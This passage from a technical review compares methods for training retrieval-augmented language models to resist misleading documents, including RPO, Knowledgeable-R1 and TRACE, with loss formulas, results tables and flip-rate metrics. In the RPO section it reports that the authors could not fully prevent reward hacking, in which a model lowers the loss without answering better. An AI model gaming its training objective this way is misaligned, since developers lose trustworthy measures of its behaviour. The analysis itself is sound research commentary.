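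Yan and colleagues' claim is better supported if it is about training in practice, which stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss DPO must reach before the model reverses its ranking of a pair depends on how strongly the starting model favoured the wrong answer. Correcting even mild errors in the starting model can require a very low loss. The table shows the required loss for a β of 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in the next update as a share of its weight when training began.

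| Starting odds for the wrong answer | Gap in nats | Loss when the answers draw level | Remaining weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.659 | 97% |
| 100 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.489 | 77% |
| 22,000 to 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 485 million to 1 | 20 | 0.127 | 24% |

The training signal weakens as the gap closes but does not vanish. A gap of 20 nats is hard to close mainly because of its size. Gaps this large are unlikely on yes-or-no questions but can easily occur on long answers. For example, a 40-token answer that is half a nat less likely per token starts 20 nats behind.

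Yan and colleagues' objection to written pairs such as those in *KnowPO* applies equally to their own pairs, because they also take an answer that the model gave without documents and score it with the documents in the prompt. The term they add to the loss does not change the initial gap.

### Adding the documents to the loss

*RPO* stands for retrieval preference optimization. Yan and colleagues treat the retrieved context as part of what the system produces, so that the reward depends on the question *x*, the answer *y* and the context *R*. The penalty now compares the joint probability of answer and context, π(*y*, *R* | *x*), with its value under the starting model. The same steps as before give a reward with a new normalising term, *Y*(*x*), which sums over all answers and all contexts and so depends only on the question. A joint probability is the probability of the context times the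 probability of the answer given that context, so the reward splits in two:

$$
r(x,y,R) = \beta\left[\,\log Y(x) + \log\frac{\pi(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(R \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,R)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,R)}\,\right]
$$

*Y*(*x*) cancels even when the two answers come with different contexts, which solves the problem of the leftover terms. For a pair with retrieved documents *D*, the loss that Yan and colleagues train with is

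$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,D)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,D)} \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)}\right)
$$

The answer terms are ordinary DPO with the documents in both prompts. The loss adds a retrieval term at the end, in which |*D*| is the length of the documents in tokens. Its sign is positive for a helpful flip, where the preferred answer came from the documents, and negative for a harmful flip. The model can therefore lower the loss by making the text of a helpful document more probable given the question, or the text of a misleading one less probable.

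Without the division by length, the retrieval term would overwhelm the others. Suppose that on a harmful flip the preferred answer has gained 3 nats relative to the dispreferred one. With β at 0.1 and no retrieval term, the loss is 0.554. If training has also made each token of a 500-token document 0.02 nats less likely, the document's total log-likelihood has fallen by 10 nats. Including that total would reduce the loss to 0.241, even though neither answer's likelihood had changed further. Dividing the total by 500 makes the reduction less than 0.001. After the division, all the document's tokens together carry the same weight as one token of an answer.

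The loss does not quite follow from the derivation. If both answers are conditioned on the same documents, their retrieval terms are equal and cancel, which leaves plain DPO. The terms remain only if one answer is conditioned on the documents and the other is not, but then the prompt for the memory answer should contain no documents. *RPO* takes the answer terms from the first case and the retrieval term from the second.

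In the derivation, π(*D* | *x*) is the probability that the system retrieves *D*. In practice, a separate search tool retrieves the documents, and training doesn't change it. Yan and colleagues substitute the language model's probability of writing the document's text, which the model never has to do in use. Any benefit must come indirectly, through weights used both to predict document text and to answer questions. The model might learn to recognise documents that suit a question, or it might lower the loss by becoming worse at predicting the text of misleading documents while answering as before. They acknowledge in their limitations that they could not fully prevent such "reward hacking".

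The loss can also have the wrong sign. For a helpful flip, they check that the retrieved text contains the reference answer. For a harmful flip, they assume the documents caused the error. If the model instead misread a good document, the loss discourages it from predicting that document's text.

### Mining the conflicts twice

Training has two stages, both with questions from Natural Questions. In the main experiments on Llama-2-7B, Yan and colleagues first ask the untrained model each question with and without documents and keep the questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. They fine-tune the model on the correct answers to these questions (SFT). The fine-tuned model then answers the questions again, with and without documents, and the new harmful and helpful flips become the preference pairs. Training with the preference loss starts from this fine-tuned model.

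The second round of mining updates the pairs after SFT, which has corrected some of the original errors and may have introduced others. Training on the old pairs would waste effort on mistakes the model no longer makes.

SFT may also do much to close large starting gaps. Its loss is highest for the least probable answers, so it concentrates on the cases that worried Yan and colleagues, whereas DPO starts by weighting every pair equally. When they skipped SFT before preference training, accuracy was 3.3 to 10.4 points lower across the four test sets, and on two of them it was lower than the untrained model's.

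They also tested whether it matters that the SFT data contains only conflicts. The table gives accuracy with retrieval after SFT alone. PopQA here means 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and RGB is based on recent news.

| Test questions | Untrained | SFT on all questions | SFT on conflicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 48.8% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
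| Natural Questions | 22.0% | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 52.5% | 48.8% | 54.3% |
| RGB | 91.6% | 80.0% | 94.6% |

SFT without the filter made the model worse on three test sets but improved it by 16 points on Natural Questions, the source of the training data, where it also beat filtered SFT by 2 points. Yan and colleagues' statement that unfiltered SFT left the model worse than before training is therefore true only of the other three sets. The unfiltered model seems to have learned things specific to Natural Questions, such as its facts or style of answer, and to have done worse on the other sets as a result.

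The filter removes questions where documents make no difference, so every remaining example depends on choosing the right source. It also removes questions the model gets wrong both with and without documents, because training on those could teach it to state answers it has no basis for. But filtering also shrinks the dataset, which by itself limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The study does not compare the filtered set with an equally small random sample, which would separate the effect of selection from the effect of size.

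### A test with only incorrect documents

The most relevant test for harmful flips uses PopQA questions for which all the retrieved information is wrong. Llama-2-7B answered 18.6 percent correctly before this training. SFT raised this to 19.5 percent, SFT followed by DPO reached 19.3, and SFT followed by *RPO* reached 23.5. DPO differs from *RPO* only in lacking the retrieval term, so the 4.2-point difference is the best evidence that the term helps. *RPO* also beat DPO on the four ordinary test sets, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

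The result supports the method more than the theory behind it. Large starting gaps could explain why DPO failed to improve on SFT, but *RPO* started with equally large gaps and did better. Yan and colleagues do not report the log-probabilities of both answers before and after training, which would show whether DPO had stalled on the pairs with the widest gaps.

The size of the gain is also hard to judge. *RPO* does not report how many questions the test contained. Even with all 1,399, chance could move each score by about 2 points in either direction, and by more with fewer questions. *RPO* also does not give the model's accuracy on these questions without documents. Since the subjects are obscure, the model may know few of the answers. If it could answer 25 percent from memory, *RPO* recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false documents, but if it could answer 50 percent, *RPO* recovered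 less than half.

Other results also suggest that switching from SFT to a preference loss doesn't always help. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared existing DPO methods on two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The gains over SFT were inconsistent across tasks and models, and the trained models often still misread the image. Training on new preference pairs that targeted those misreadings beat the strongest existing DPO method by 3.6 percent on questions about images. For a developer with limited time, improving the pairs may therefore be a safer choice than changing the loss.

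### Settings for β, adapters and the learning rate

The medical studies all train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. The rank is the width of the narrow matrices, and a second setting, alpha, scales their product by alpha divided by rank. LoRA suits DPO because switching off a newly added adapter restores the starting model, so training doesn't require a second copy in memory.

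Chen and colleagues report the clearest settings, with a learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, 64 pairs per update and three passes through the data. The published command for aiming-lab's *MMedPO*, a related method for medical images that does not use retrieval, sets a rank of 128, an alpha of 256, three passes and a learning rate of 10<sup>−7</sup>. RAG-Gym's *RAG-MedQA-DPO*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer medical exam questions from retrieved documents, has a rank of 256 and an alpha of 512, so both adapters scale the product by 2. The learning rate Chen and colleagues report is 200 times that of *MMedPO*, which suggests that a developer should test several values instead of copying one.

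*RULE* gives a learning rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> and 360 passes, but the surrounding text is about the retriever, so copying these settings for preference fine-tuning would be a mistake. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 in about four hours on four graphics processors. Making 360 passes over the 1,579 pairs from IU-Xray in that time would mean processing almost 40 pairs a second, which is not realistic for a model of that size.

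Papers report β even less often. In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues tuned their settings by a systematic search but do not give the β they chose. Yan and colleagues give a learning rate of 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and one pass for SFT. For the preference stage, they say only that they "strictly followed" the original DPO paper, where the default β is 0.1.

A developer can choose β more deliberately by first measuring the starting gaps, which takes one run of the starting model over the pairs, with the documents in the prompt, to record each answer's log-probability. For a pair with a gap of 10 nats, a β of 0.1 leaves 54 percent of the pair's initial weight when the two answers become equally likely. A β of 0.5 leaves about 1 percent, so training would probably stall before the answer changed.

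The same two log-probabilities are worth recording throughout training. A common measure of progress is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has become more probable relative to the other since training began. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a rise in this share does not establish that the model's responses are better. The share could reach 100 percent with every harmful flip still in place. A better measure of whether the flips are disappearing is the share of pairs in which the right answer is now more probable than the other when the documents are in the prompt.

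## Generating the comparisons during training

Every harmful flip in a mined dataset is a mistake made by the starting model, so the dataset goes out of date as training changes the model. DPO keeps training on a pair even after the model gets it right. In the nodule example, with β at 0.1, the pair still has 85 percent of its original weight at that point. A new mistake, such as ignoring a report the model used to read correctly, has no weight because no pair contains it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this mismatch as the main limitation of standard DPO. Its remedy is online DPO, which samples several answers from the current model at every step, scores them, pairs the best with the worst and applies the usual loss. Pan and colleagues warn that repeated scoring can be expensive if it needs human annotators or another model. For short factual questions, a text match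 against the reference answer is enough.

On general tasks, fresh comparisons usually help. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO clearly beat DPO on a fixed dataset, and that a "semi-online" version, which updates the sampling model less often, came close to online DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by another model and did much better with its own. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model's own samples were not always more effective, and concluded that the mismatch between the data and the model may not be the main factor.

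### New pairs in rounds, and a choice at test time

*RAG-DDR* (Li, Mei and colleagues, 2025), an early method for retrieval, samples answers to each question with and without documents, in five rounds at each of five temperature settings (which control randomness). The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the dispreferred one, whichever prompt they came from. The DPO loss then compares the two with the documents in the prompt. Training runs for two rounds.

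The table shows how often Llama-3-8B still answered correctly with documents, among questions it could answer without them. The questions it no longer answered correctly are harmful flips.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | T-REx (fact lookup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| SFT | 81.0% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| One round | 88.4% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| Two rounds | 89.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

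Most of the benefit came in the first round, although on T-REx the second round added almost as much. The second round lowered the T-REx figure for a smaller model, MiniCPM-2.4B, from 78.5 to 74.8 percent. Li and colleagues did not compare the second round with a second pass over the old pairs, so the second round's gains could come from more training rather than newer comparisons.

*Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model compare its answers at inference time instead. The model answers once without documents and once with them, explaining each answer, then reads both and picks one. The comparison cannot go out of date because it always uses the model's current answers, but each question takes three responses instead of one.

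This method still uses fixed training data, and the errors in it come from GPT-3.5, not the model being trained. GPT-3.5 answered 11,756 questions with and without documents, and Weng and colleagues kept the 3,756 where exactly one of the two answers was right. They expanded these to 21,928 pairs by using answers to similar questions as extra wrong answers. They then used DPO to train their model to pick the right answer when the prompt contained both candidates in random order. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B without worked examples in the prompt.

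| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Documents | 51.0% | 59.8% |
| Choice between the two, untrained | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Choice between the two, trained | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Each test had only 500 questions, so the 2.6-point gain over ordinary retrieval on Natural Questions could be chance. The 7.2-point gain on TriviaQA is more convincing, but not all of it came from choosing better between candidates, because training also improved the model's answers with documents. Of 100 remaining TriviaQA errors, the model had picked the wrong candidate in only 12, and in 51 neither its memory nor the documents had the necessary information.

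### Reinforcement learning with two prompts

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduced Knowledgeable-R1, which makes new comparisons throughout training. It extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model samples several answers to one prompt, and a grader gives each a reward, here 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to an advantage:

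$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G) + \varepsilon}
$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward, *G* is the set of rewards it is compared with, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Ordinary GRPO fails on the worst harmful flips. If a misleading document makes every sampled answer wrong, all the rewards are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The model may answer correctly without the document, but it almost never does with the document in the prompt.

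Knowledgeable-R1 therefore samples 16 answers without context (memory answers) and 16 with it (context answers). It uses the memory answers twice.

| Answer | Prompt in which training changes its probability | Rewards it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | Without context | Other memory answers (local advantage) |
| Context answer | With context | Other context answers (local advantage), then all answers (global advantage), added together |
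| Memory answer, used again | With context | All answers (global advantage) |

The last row deals directly with harmful flips. The model wrote the answer without seeing the documents, and training changes how likely it is to write the same text when they are present. The text includes the reasoning before the answer, so training also teaches the model to reason as it would without the documents. The three objectives have equal weight, and GRPO's usual clipping limits the size of each update.

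This arrangement also avoids much of the problem Yan and colleagues saw in DPO, where a memory answer may be very improbable once the documents are in the prompt. The update depends on the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability just before the update, both with the documents present. That ratio starts at 1 however improbable the answer is, so a correct memory answer gets a full-strength update. A large gap in probability still takes many updates to close, and since training makes only one pass through the data, the model has to learn a general habit from many questions.

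### One group of answers

Suppose the model answers the nodule question, whose correct answer is "No", four times from the image alone and four times with the misleading report. The rewards in this example are invented, and the method's own experiments use only text.

- Without the report, the model answers "No" three times and "Yes" once, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.
- With the report, it answers "Yes" all four times, for rewards of 0.

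The memory answers have a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. All eight answers together have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Answer | Prompt being trained | Local advantage | Global advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" from memory (3) | Without the report | +0.58 | | +0.58 |
| "Yes" from memory (1) | Without the report | −1.73 | | −1.73 |
| "Yes" with the report (4) | With the report | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
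| "No" from memory, used again (3) | With the report | | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| "Yes" from memory, used again (1) | With the report | | −0.77 | −0.77 × κ |

Ordinary GRPO would use only the four context answers, whose local advantages are all 0. The global comparison makes "Yes" less likely and "No" more likely when the report is in the prompt. If the report were right and the memory answers wrong, the same calculation would make answers that agree with the report more likely, so one procedure handles both harmful and helpful flips.

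The factor κ in the last row reduces the penalty for falling back on a wrong memory. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with DPO's β.) Retrieved context is right more often than memory in most training data, so full penalties could teach the model to abandon its memory altogether. After each batch the method sets

$$
\kappa = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S_{\text{context}} - S_{+}}{S_{-}},\; 0.01,\; 1\right)
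$$

where *S*<sub>context</sub> is the sum of the context answers' advantages, *S*<sub>+</sub> the sum of the positive advantages of memory answers used again, and *S*<sub>−</sub> the sum of their negative ones. "Clip" keeps the result between 0.01 and 1.

Advantages sum to zero within each comparison, so the fraction reduces to 2*S*<sub>+</sub>/|*S*<sub>−</sub>| − 1. The penalty therefore applies in full when memory does at least as well as context, and falls to 1 percent when the memory answers' negative advantages are about twice their positive ones. κ would be 1 for the group above.

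In training on ConFiQA, the benchmark of altered facts from *Context-DPO*, κ fell from 0.23 to 0.01 by the eighth step. The paper interprets this as a growing penalty for departing from correct memories. Under its formula, however, the fall means that memory answers did much worse than context answers overall, and that wrong ones were barely penalized. Adjusting κ during training may matter little. On questions with every fact altered, a κ fixed at 0.01 averaged 56.0 percent across correct and false contexts, compared with 56.4 for the adaptive version and 48.1 for a κ of 1. On single-fact questions, the adaptive version led by about 2 points.

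A low κ can reward the model for guessing. When the model guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question from memory, about half of its answers earn a positive advantage and half a negative one. With full penalties these balance, so ignoring the documents brings no net reward. With κ at 0.01, wrong guesses are barely penalized, so ignoring the documents brings a net reward.

### Results with false and correct context

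The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the ConFiQA tests, half of the training contexts were correct and half were altered. The reference answer was always the true one, so a high score means the model resisted the altered text. *Context-DPO* had instead rewarded following it. The GRPO comparison sampled 32 answers per question, all with context. The table gives exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B.

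| Method | False context, one fact | False context, one of several facts altered | False context, all facts altered | Correct context, same three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no context | 32.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% | 31.7 / 27.7 / 24.7% |
| Untrained, with context | 11.3% | 13.5% | 8.1% | 74.4 / 65.7 / 66.4% |
| SFT | 22.0% | 24.9% | 21.1% | 74.7 / 72.0 / 77.7% |
| GRPO | 26.0% | 26.9% | 19.7% | 80.0 / 77.6 / 77.4% |
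| Knowledgeable-R1 | 29.4% | 43.9% | 37.3% | 80.9 / 75.1 / 75.5% |

With every fact altered, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 37.3 percent, nearly twice the GRPO score. It also beat the untrained model without context, which was shown no false text, partly because training improved the model's recall. On the questions with one of several facts altered, Knowledgeable-R1 raised the model's score without context from 25.9 to 36.7 percent, while GRPO raised it to 31.5. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore led GRPO by 5 points without context and by 17 with it, so most of its advantage comes from how it handles the documents. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examined the recall effect separately by applying reinforcement learning to factual questions with no documents and no written reasoning.

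The result is weaker on single-fact questions. Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by 3.4 points but scored below the untrained model answering without context, so a false document still did net harm.

The paper also reports results for only the questions that the untrained model answered correctly without context. When all facts in the context were altered, the untrained model kept 20 percent of these correct answers, GRPO kept 47 percent and Knowledgeable-R1 kept 80 percent. The 22.89 percent gain in the abstract is the average of Knowledgeable-R1's leads over GRPO on this subset, which were about 32 and 33 points on questions with several facts and 3.5 points on questions with one.

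The second use of the memory answers accounts for most of this. Without the objective that trains memory answers in their original prompt, the model still kept 76 percent of its correct answers. Removing the second use as well leaves plain GRPO, which kept 47 percent.

When the context was correct, Knowledgeable-R1 did far better than the untrained model but not always as well as GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored about 2 points below GRPO on both sets with several facts and 1 point above on the other set. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 11 points below GRPO when the context held several correct facts (the same questions as the "all facts altered" set), so the abstract's claim of "without degradation" is too strong. Doubling the weight of the context objective removed the 7-billion-parameter model's shortfall, and it then scored 78.0 percent with correct context and 32.7 percent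 with false context, better than GRPO on both.

Results were mixed on contexts that contradict themselves. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 1 point higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and 3 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper's text claims the best result on both. On a Chinese pharmacists' exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.5 percent without documents and 62.2 percent with irrelevant ones. After Knowledgeable-R1 training, it scored 67.6 percent with the irrelevant documents, about a point above both SFT and GRPO.

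### Learning from recorded debates

TRACE (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Parameters vs. Context*) returns to a fixed dataset but collects more wrong answers for it. The model to be trained answers first without context, then with it. It defends or revises the second answer in a debate of up to five rounds, while a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, criticises it and a third model decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues save the right answers and up to two wrong ones from each debate. They also label which source supports the reference answer, and drop the question if neither does. The debate takes place only while they build the dataset.

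For one-token answers, and leaving out the weights for each type of example, the central loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \lambda \log\left(1 - \pi(y^- \mid x)\right)
$$

where *y*<sup>+</sup> is the right answer, *y*<sup>−</sup> a wrong one from the debate, and λ the weight on suppressing it. Longer answers use an average over tokens. The first term is SFT, and the second, called unlikelihood, lowers the wrong answer's probability.

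Unlike DPO, this loss doesn't include the starting model, so it behaves differently. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.08, the unlikelihood term drops from 0.92 to 0.08, so training does little more to reduce a mistake the model now rarely makes. The SFT term also keeps raising the probability of the right answer, whereas DPO can lower the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers.

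Huang and colleagues found that this training made some models stop too early. One model wrote "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom". To correct this, the researchers gave extra weight to the last tokens of each answer and penalised ending it early. This table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged across the three ConFiQA sets.

| Method | Correct context | False context |
|---|---|---|
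| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |
| TRACE | 89.6% | 41.4% |
| TRACE without debate | 86.2% | 39.3% |
| TRACE without the completeness terms | 85.0% | 37.8% |

The version without debate is the closest of these to training on mined errors. It uses only the model's own answers with and without context, but it beats Knowledgeable-R1 on both averages, and debate adds only 2 to 3 points. So a fixed dataset can compete with comparisons made during training.

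This comparison has two weaknesses. The scores for the other methods match those in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper to two decimal places, so Huang and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Exact matching also rewards complete wording as well as correct facts. In one published example, Knowledgeable-R1 scored zero for answering "First Lady" when the reference answer was "First Lady of the United States". TRACE led by less than 1 point on false contexts without its completeness terms.

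On Llama-3.1-8B, Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false contexts better than TRACE when one of several facts was altered (55.4 versus 50.2 percent). It also outperformed TRACE with both models on HotpotQA, which mixes useful passages with irrelevant ones.

### Cost, data and stability

| Method | Model answers per training question | When | Hardware reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RULE* | 2 | Before training | 4 graphics processors |
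| *RAG-DDR* | At least 25 | Before each round | Not stated |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 32 | Throughout training | 8 H100s |
| TRACE | 1, plus up to 5 rounds of debate | Before training | RTX 4090s |

Knowledgeable-R1 took 98 minutes per pass through the data, 24 percent longer than GRPO's 79. The gap between Knowledgeable-R1 and training on mined pairs is probably much larger, since Knowledgeable-R1 generates 16 times as many answers, with their reasoning. A developer can also reuse mined pairs to try several values of β, while reinforcement learning has to generate new answers for each setting. TRACE can train on consumer hardware because it uses LoRA adapters, though its debates also require running a 32-billion-parameter critic.

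All these methods need questions with reference answers. Knowledgeable-R1 doesn't need a developer to find the flips first, but it does need enough bad contexts. With one of several facts altered, its accuracy on false contexts was 43.9 percent when half the training contexts were false, 29.3 percent when a quarter were, and 17.3 percent when only 1 percent were. GRPO scored 14.3 percent in the last case. The paper argues that the remaining lead shows an ability to recognise unreliable context, but a 3-point lead is weak evidence for that when most of the resistance has disappeared. A developer whose retriever rarely returns misleading contexts would have to search for them or write them, much as with preference pairs.

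The Knowledgeable-R1 paper reports no collapse in more than 200 training runs, including its GRPO runs, but it does not report how much the scores varied between repeated runs. Training without collapse also doesn't guarantee a useful result on new data. On a later benchmark in *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), a different trained controller scored below the plain model it was meant to improve.

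The Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE experiments don't include DPO on mined harmful flips, so neither method has been compared directly with it. The closest test of DPO against reinforcement learning is in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), which used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B for the opposite goal, following the document. On a test of altered facts, DPO on fixed pairs raised the share of answers that followed the document by 8.7 points, while GRPO that rewarded the document's answer raised it by 0.8 points. The share counts only answers that followed either the document or memory.

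One explanation is that GRPO can reinforce only the answers it samples, while a preference pair supplies the desired answer. Gupta and Gupta tested this by first using SFT to make the document's answer appear in more samples, but GRPO then added only 0.1 points. The methods they compared also differed in data and training budget, and none inserted answers from a second prompt the way Knowledgeable-R1 does. Still, the result shows that sampling during training does not always beat a fixed dataset.

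A developer who already has mined pairs can pause training, mine the questions again with the current model, and continue on the new pairs, which takes less compute than generating pairs continuously. Yan and colleagues did this once in *RPO*, between SFT and preference training. The semi-online results suggest that occasional updates can give most of the benefit of continuous ones, although those experiments did not involve retrieval.

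## Measuring whether the balance improved

Developers need a test that distinguishes better judgement in the trained model from simple distrust of documents. Overall accuracy can't do this because it combines harmful and helpful flips. The over-reliance ratio, which is the share of wrong answers with context that are harmful flips, can't either.

### Three accuracies and two flip rates

A full test runs the same questions three times: without context, with helpful context that supports the reference answer, and with misleading context that supports a wrong answer. A model that ignores its documents has the same accuracy in all three runs. A model that follows every document scores close to 100 percent with helpful context and close to 0 with misleading context. A well-balanced model is much more accurate with helpful context than with none, and only slightly less accurate with misleading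 context.

Those runs need documents that someone has chosen or written. With whatever documents the search step returns, two further rates show how often retrieval does harm and good. The harmful flip rate, *h*, is the negative flip rate that Restrepo and colleagues used, here the share of questions right without context that retrieval turns wrong. The helpful flip rate, *u*, is the share of questions wrong without context that retrieval turns right. If *a* is the accuracy without context, then

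$$
\text{accuracy with context} = a(1-h) + (1-a)u
\qquad
\text{over-reliance ratio} = \frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)(1-u)}
$$

When a model makes fewer helpful flips, *u* falls and more of its wrong answers stay wrong. That increases the denominator of the over-reliance ratio, so the ratio falls even if harmful flips are as common as before.

The table returns to the invented set of 200 X-ray questions and adds two invented models, A and B, after training.

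| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 110 | 110 | 116 |
| Harmful flips | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Helpful flips | 30 | 10 | 28 |
| Wrong both times | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| Over-reliance ratio | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Harmful flip rate | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| Helpful flip rate | 43% | 14% | 40% |
| Accuracy without context | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy with context | 70% | 60% | 72% |

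Both models lowered the over-reliance ratio from 33 to 25 percent. Model A repaired no harmful flips and lost two-thirds of its helpful ones. Model B repaired six harmful flips and lost two helpful ones. Even Model B's result would be weak evidence in a real test, because a flip rate of 15 percent measured on 130 questions has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Other measures have similar gaps. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. All 11 models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 75 percent. In the invented example, the rate is 90 percent before training, 90 percent for Model A and 93 percent for Model B, so it correctly shows no repair in Model A. But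 it doesn't reflect the 20 helpful flips that Model A lost, and a model that ignored every document would score 100 percent. KnowPO's robustness score has a related weakness, since it measures agreement with the model's own earlier answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

A flip rate also needs a stated denominator. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues report a "context bias" of 30 percent for GPT-4o, defined as choosing the document's answer when the model's own was correct. The 61 percent given earlier for the same model is a share of only the cases in which its own answer was right and the document was wrong. The 30 percent is probably a share of all cases, because for every model in the study, context bias, accuracy and the opposite error (keeping a wrong answer when the document is right) add up to less than 100 percent, as shares of one total would.

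After training, the developer has to choose whether to compare the model's answers with context against its own answers without context or against the untrained model's. If the trained model has forgotten some facts, it gets those questions wrong even without context. Under the first comparison, those questions drop out of the denominator of its harmful flip rate, so the rate may improve because of the forgetting. Also comparing against the untrained model's answers would reveal the loss.

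### Flips that the documents did not cause

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the documents' content. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined questions for which a new search method missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. With one new method, 16.8 percent of the answers to these questions went from right to wrong, compared with 6.3 percent in a control sample of the same size. A developer measuring such harmful flips needs a comparable baseline, which could come from asking each question twice with the same prompt.

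Repeating the prompt doesn't catch everything, because adding or removing any input can shift a model's general lean towards "yes" or "no". *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on three sets of yes-or-no medical questions. On the same questions, the models answered "yes" 49 percent of the time with the real image, 30 percent with a black image and 29 percent with a random medical image. Adding reports to a prompt could cause a similar shift, whatever the reports contain. A run with unrelated reports of the same length would measure that effect.

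When a question has several possible answers, it also helps to check whether a model that changes its answer switches to the one the misleading text implies. *MC-CXR* (2026) did this with chest X-rays, counting only decisions that a model had made correctly from the image alone. A misleading preliminary note flipped 78.1 percent of these decisions, and 85.3 percent of the flipped decisions matched the label the note implied. Across all the misleading texts, 75 percent of the switched answers matched the text. When the misleading context was visual, only 18 percent matched it, so most of those errors look more like general confusion than copying.

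This check doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, because the only wrong answer is always the one a misleading report implies. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a nodule, and it answers "Yes" when the image is clear but the report mentions one. It may have followed the report, or it may answer "Yes" to everything. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) separates these cases with pairs of items in which the image and the text swap roles. In this example, the second item would pair an X-ray that shows a nodule with a report of clear lungs. A model that follows the text would now answer "No", whereas a model that always answers "Yes" would not change its answer.

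### Accuracy and over-reliance after preference training

In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues give the accuracy of LLaVA-Med-1.5 with and without each part of their system. "Calibrated" means their statistical procedure chose the number of reports.

| | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 75.47% | 63.03% | 75.79% |
| Untrained, plain retrieval | 77.15% | 66.21% | 67.35% |
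| Untrained, calibrated retrieval | 78.62% | 80.61% | 76.54% |
| Preference training, plain retrieval | 84.07% | 84.81% | 80.14% |
| Preference training, calibrated retrieval | 87.84% | 87.12% | 83.92% |

On MIMIC-CXR, plain retrieval lowered the untrained model's accuracy by more than 8 points. Preference training raised it to 4 points above the untrained model's score without reports. With calibrated retrieval, preference training added 9.2 points on IU-Xray, 6.5 on FairVLMed and 7.4 on MIMIC-CXR. Most of the 24-point total gain on FairVLMed came from adding reports and choosing how many to use, which did not require fine-tuning the model.

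On average, the full system's accuracy is 22 percent higher than the untrained model's in relative terms. The 47.4 percent improvement in the abstract also covers report writing, which Xia and colleagues scored by how much each report's wording overlapped with a radiologist's. Such scores can rise when a model copies stock phrases from similar reports.

The table shows only net effects, but combining it with the over-reliance ratios gives an estimate of both flip rates before training. This assumes that Xia and colleagues measured the ratios on the same test questions with plain retrieval.

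| Untrained model | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip rate | 14% | 25% | 25% |
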